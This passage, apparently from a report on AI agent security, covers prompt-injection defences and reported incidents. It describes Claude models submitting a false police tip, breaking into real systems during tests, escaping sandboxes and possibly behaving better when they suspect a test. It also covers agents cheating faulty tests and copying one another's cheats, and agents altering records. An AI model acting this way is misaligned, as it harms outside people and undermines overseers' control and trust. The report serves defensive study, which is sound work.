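How well the classifiers work matters more than having them. In an earlier browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

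Screening takes extra computation, and false alarms can stop legitimate work. Anthropic's attack rates don't measure how many ordinary tasks the safeguards disrupt. Auto mode also changes the user's role by replacing requests for approval with a classifier's decisions.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what an injection can do even when a model falls for it. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps the model that plans the work away from the text that outsiders can write. For the inbox summary, it would work roughly like this:

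1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows the result to the user.
2. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy. The policy might, for instance, forbid sending text from a private email to an outside address.

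A line in an email can't make this agent forward messages, because the program has no step for sending them and the model that read the line has no tools. The line could still make the summary rhyme, and a more hostile one could insert false information. CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes and where data may go, but it doesn't ensure that the content is true.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences. One removes tools the task shouldn't need, another marks outside text so the model can recognise it, and the third repeats the user's request after the tool results. CaMeL caused a "comparatively modest" drop in completed tasks.

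The drawbacks should be greater for some jobs than for others. An agent can plan how to "Summarise my inbox" before reading any emails, but for "Do whatever my manager asks in her latest email", it must either let the email shape its actions or ask the user to approve them. Someone also has to write policies that are strict enough to stop private data from leaving by a permitted route but loose enough to allow normal work.

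The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

### A low rate or a guarantee?

Developers and security researchers disagree about whether better training and screening can solve the problem. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote in 2026 that layered defences could reduce unseen kinds of attack to approximately zero. He cited a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode and recorded no successful attacks. The fall in attack success rates from one Claude model to the next, and the rates of zero for browsing in auto mode, are also consistent with his claim.

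The security expert Bruce Schneier had taken the opposite view in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Soon after the Trajectory Labs result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported attack success rates of 60% to 80% against the same model and mode, in a small sample. The two results are compatible because the 720 runs without a successful attack are good evidence about the 72 scenarios tested, whereas wunderwuzzi, a security researcher, designed an attack for this particular target. wunderwuzzi concluded that auto mode doesn't replace running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

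Much of the dispute is about what counts as solving the problem. Missing one message in a thousand is excellent for a spam filter, because each miss does little harm. That rate is poor for an agent that can empty a bank account, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A design that limits the agent to a fixed set of actions can stop an attack nobody has seen before, because it doesn't have to recognise the attack. However, it doesn't suit the many jobs that require an agent to change its plan after reading something.

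On this evidence, training and screening make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but they can't be the only protection for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. Such actions need a limit that still holds when the model acts on hostile content, such as a withheld permission, a rule on where data can flow, or a requirement that a person approve the action.

### When agents pass the text on

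In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so hostile content can pass between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of an attacker who stores an injection in a company's database. The agent that queries the database may be unable to do anything dangerous, but its reply can carry the injection to an agent that can. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread this way in several multi-agent frameworks, including AutoGen.

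Dividing tools among agents therefore gives less protection than it seems to. In Magentic-One, WebSurfer reads web pages and ComputerTerminal runs programs, so neither agent can do both. But the Orchestrator connects them, so the team can still read an outsider's text and run code. AutoGen's group chat spreads content even more widely, because the manager sends each message to every other member.

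A message from another agent may also look more trustworthy than the web page it is based on. If a subagent reports a planted claim as its own finding, the lead agent can't see from the report that an outsider wrote it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 mentions preliminary evidence that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the origin labels attached when data moves between agents. They can also restrict what a reading agent may return. If its job is to find a delivery date, the scaffold can accept only a date. An injection could still change the date, but it couldn't pass other text to the next agent. A reviewing agent gives weaker protection because it may read the same hostile text.

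### Vetting tools from other people

The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to connect an agent to tools that someone else runs. The owner of the tool server writes the tool descriptions, and the scaffold normally loads them into the agent's context, so a hostile description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. If the agent does call it, the owner receives the arguments and chooses what text to return.

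A tool with an honest owner can also return hostile content, because a reliable email or code-hosting service returns whatever strangers have written in messages and comments. Vetting the owner helps with malicious tools, but it doesn't make the results safe.

Reading the descriptions is sensible but can be a lot of work when a server offers dozens of tools. One review also isn't enough if the owner can later change the tools' descriptions or code. A company can keep using the version it has approved and review any update before accepting it. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the company can detect a changed description but may have no way to see changed code.

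Permissions limit the damage from anything the review misses. A calendar tool that only needs to find free times shouldn't have a login that can also read email. It also helps to keep tools that return public text out of sessions with access to secrets, and to disconnect servers that a task doesn't need.

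## What happens when an agent uses its tools beyond its instructions?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues warned that letting agents change outside systems by running code or calling functions, for example to install packages, "could be risky". By 2026, agents had caused more serious trouble with no attacker involved. Claude models sent a false murder tip to the police and, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Permissions, sandboxes and human approval can prevent many such actions, as long as software outside the model enforces them.

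### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

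Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on the police site. Claude filled in the form to say that it might have information about one of the cases.

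Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). By then, 81 days had passed. The police had not known about the tip, but they found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026), and said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

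Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't seem to fit the Philadelphia case well, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that a restriction blocked Claude. The task was very broad, the form was live, and nobody had to approve the submission.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In the Philadelphia case, though, a spam label on the police site, rather than an Anthropic safeguard, kept the tip from going further.

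Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the cut-off will last until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents. According to the same report, Anthropic said that its alignment training isn't yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Customers' agents depend on those skills too, but the cut-off covers only Anthropic's own evaluations.

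### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed earlier in 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner.

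Human error explains how the models reached real systems, but only partly explains what they did there. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop it, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

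In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately enabled internet access for a test in which Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. The safeguards in Anthropic's generally available models were off, so the 21% isn't an estimate for those models.

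### OpenAI's shelved model and the European Commission

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Without published rates, we can't tell how much worse it was than the models OpenAI released. The decision shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product over such behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

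On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

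It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that a research exemption covers such testing. The obvious counterargument is that the affected organisations were not taking part in any research.

### What a rate of 3.1% shows

Anthropic tested how often its models would leave a deliberately weakened sandbox, counting the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

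The fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newer models is negligible. A well-built sandbox would block many of these attempts, so the rates measure what a model tends to do when the sandbox is weak, not how often agents escape in normal use.

The rates are hard to apply outside the test because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

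Let a be the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, s its rate of misbehaviour in those scenarios, and u its rate in the others. The measured rate is

m = a·s + (1 − a)·u

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then s = 0 and

u = m / (1 − a) = 0.031 / 0.04 ≈ 78%

The calculation shows that when a model suspects a test nearly every time, a low measured rate is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. It doesn't estimate Mythos 5.2's real rate, because the 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. If suspicion makes no difference, u is 3.1%.

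Suspicion could also explain part of the improvement since Mythos 5, but probably not all of it, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 while apparently voicing less suspicion.

Conversely, a model that has learned to expect tests may mistake a real system for a simulated one and treat an attack on it as harmless.

### Nobody's job

Models that are careful on their own can be less careful in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. They used five Claude models and ran each setup about 30 times.

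In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that caught 27 of them without a single false alarm would cost

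(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28 than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The gap between a team and a single agent isn't always larger for stronger models. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles that would attract many views and contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview's team trailed the single agent by only 3 points, while the other four models' teams trailed by 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves when working alone, or from how the team behaves on another task.

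Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer worked on one module, and none was responsible for checking whether the whole program was safe. To test this explanation, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. They estimated how much better each setup did than the ordinary team, before and after accounting for those three behaviours.

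| Setup, sepsis task | Gain over ordinary team (points) | Gain after accounting for the three behaviours (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This analysis is only suggestive, because the experimenters did not control which runs included a test or a fix. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

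The evidence on the remedies is stronger because the researchers assigned them. The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and had authority to change any file. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible, having them report concerns to the manager, and having them review one another's code for safety didn't reliably help. Those setups also told the agents to care about safety, so the lead's success seems to come from giving one agent both the duty and the power to act on it.

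The manager wrote a safety document listing the requirements before dividing the work. This seems to have made each programmer more cautious without leading to more checks. Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable remedy. On the news task, it brought most teams to within a few points of the single agent, although the team with Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. A similar ethics lead also helped teams of Opus 4.1 agents that wrote consulting proposals.

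"Safer" has a narrow meaning in these tasks, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at $4,000 per patient. The study includes only Claude models, so teams of other models may respond differently.

### When one agent cheats

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to get past the test, which its instructions forbade.

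Only 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this first-round difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

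In the next rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. The record had shown them working code, even though it was marked "rejected". A developer could keep rejected work out of the record, but repairing the faulty test would remove the reason to cheat.

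Warnings from honest agents were more effective, especially early on. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheater, compared with 12 when an honest agent had also posted a warning and 2 after a second warning. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, cheating did carry over within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record.

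These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an honest agent can usually pass the tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models or settings may give different results, since Vaid cites another experiment in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

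### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. For an agent that pays a company's suppliers, a developer could apply it in four steps:

1. List what the job needs, such as reading invoices, looking up suppliers and preparing payments.
2. Give the agent its own account with those permissions only. It could not change a supplier's bank details, for example.
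3. Add limits on amounts and time, such as a maximum payment and a login that expires every evening.
4. Have the payment software enforce the limits, so that they hold whatever the model writes.

The fourth step matters most for a persistent agent, because the model can ignore an instruction to stop but can't take an action it lacks permission for. In another of Anthropic's October cases, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A browser tool that could fill in forms but not send them would have prevented both this and the Philadelphia tip.

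An agent with restricted permissions gets stuck whenever the job needs something the developer didn't foresee, and a person has to grant the extra access. This may often be a small problem. In the *Eta Given Delta* test described earlier, removing two of three tool servers didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks the models solved. The main weakness of permissions is that they cover a type of action and not its purpose, so an agent allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

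A sandbox applies the same principle to code. The developer starts with no network access and no files, adds what the task needs, and, before the agent begins, checks from inside the sandbox that nothing else is reachable. Some evidence suggests that sandboxes contain agents when developers set them up properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. The company did find that models had used mistakes in how staff configured the sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system.

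Configuration is therefore the main weakness, as the four break-ins also show. Without internet access, however, an agent can't do work that depends on live websites. Offline tests may also look more artificial, which could make a model more likely to suspect that it is being tested.

### Undoing and approving actions

Developers can make many actions reversible. The payment agent could save each payment as a draft, hold it for a day, and send it only if nobody objects. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the code, and a database can keep the old version of every record.

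Being able to reverse an agent's actions is valuable because agents often don't notice their own mistakes, such as the unrequested changes that many failed attempts left behind in the ThinkingBox benchmark. A saved copy would let a company restore its records once somebody noticed the mistake. Keeping actions reversible causes delay, takes extra storage and sometimes creates confusion over which version is current. The main weakness is that some effects can't be undone, such as a stranger reading a confidential email.

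For actions like that, a person can decide before the agent acts:

1. The developer lists the consequential actions, such as sending money, deleting data, publishing something or contacting an outsider.
2. When the agent requests one of them, the scaffold pauses and shows the exact action, including the recipient and the amount.
3. The person approves, changes or refuses it.
4. The scaffold carries out only what the person approved. If nobody answers, it does nothing.

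The default in the last step is important, and it is the opposite of the default in AutoGen's `ALWAYS` mode, where skipping a turn lets the code run.

The evidence for requiring human approval comes mainly from incidents it could have stopped. Anyone shown the Philadelphia form would almost certainly have refused to send it. But these incidents can't show how well people review actions when they have to do it all day. Reviewing 1,000 tool calls at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and after hundreds of harmless requests a person may develop approval fatigue and start approving them unread.

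Asking a reviewer to approve every tool call can be less safe than asking about only a few. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer tired from checking them all might catch three of the harmful calls, so seven get through. If the reviewer sees only the 50 most consequential calls, and these include eight of the harmful ones, they might stay alert and catch 90% of the eight. On average, about three harmful calls then get through, including the two that nobody reviewed. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real, and the benefit of asking less often depends on the developer choosing the right 50 calls.

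A classifier can take over some of this work. Anthropic now runs one during its own tests to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. People then have to review only a small number of cases, but the classifier can miss some attempts.

### Logs and a responsible agent

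A log lets people find out what an agent did and who or what authorised it. The scaffold should record every tool call with its arguments, result and any approval, and keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, so an agent's own account of its work isn't enough.

Anthropic found the four break-ins by searching its logs, but the process was slow. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. The fourth break-in, from January 2026, was in that set, and Anthropic found it only after noticing the omission in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as severe.

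A log of an agent's actions helps only if somebody looks at it in time. It also creates a privacy risk, because it may contain customers' messages and company secrets. In 2023, Wu and colleagues called both for developers to protect users' conversations and for users to be able to trace the agents' decisions.

In a team, one agent should also be responsible for the safety of the whole result. In Srinivasan and colleagues' most reliable setup, the lead agent writes down the safety requirements, names one agent to enforce them, and gives it the authority to test and change everyone's work. The extra checking uses more tokens, and the team may accept a more expensive or less profitable result.

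Letting a safety lead agent change any file partly conflicts with the principle of least privilege, because an agent with that access can do more damage. A developer could give the lead broad access to the project's files but to nothing outside the project. If the lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team, it may miss the same problems they do. And an agent can't answer to the police or to a customer, so the company still needs a named person who receives the alerts and can shut the system down.
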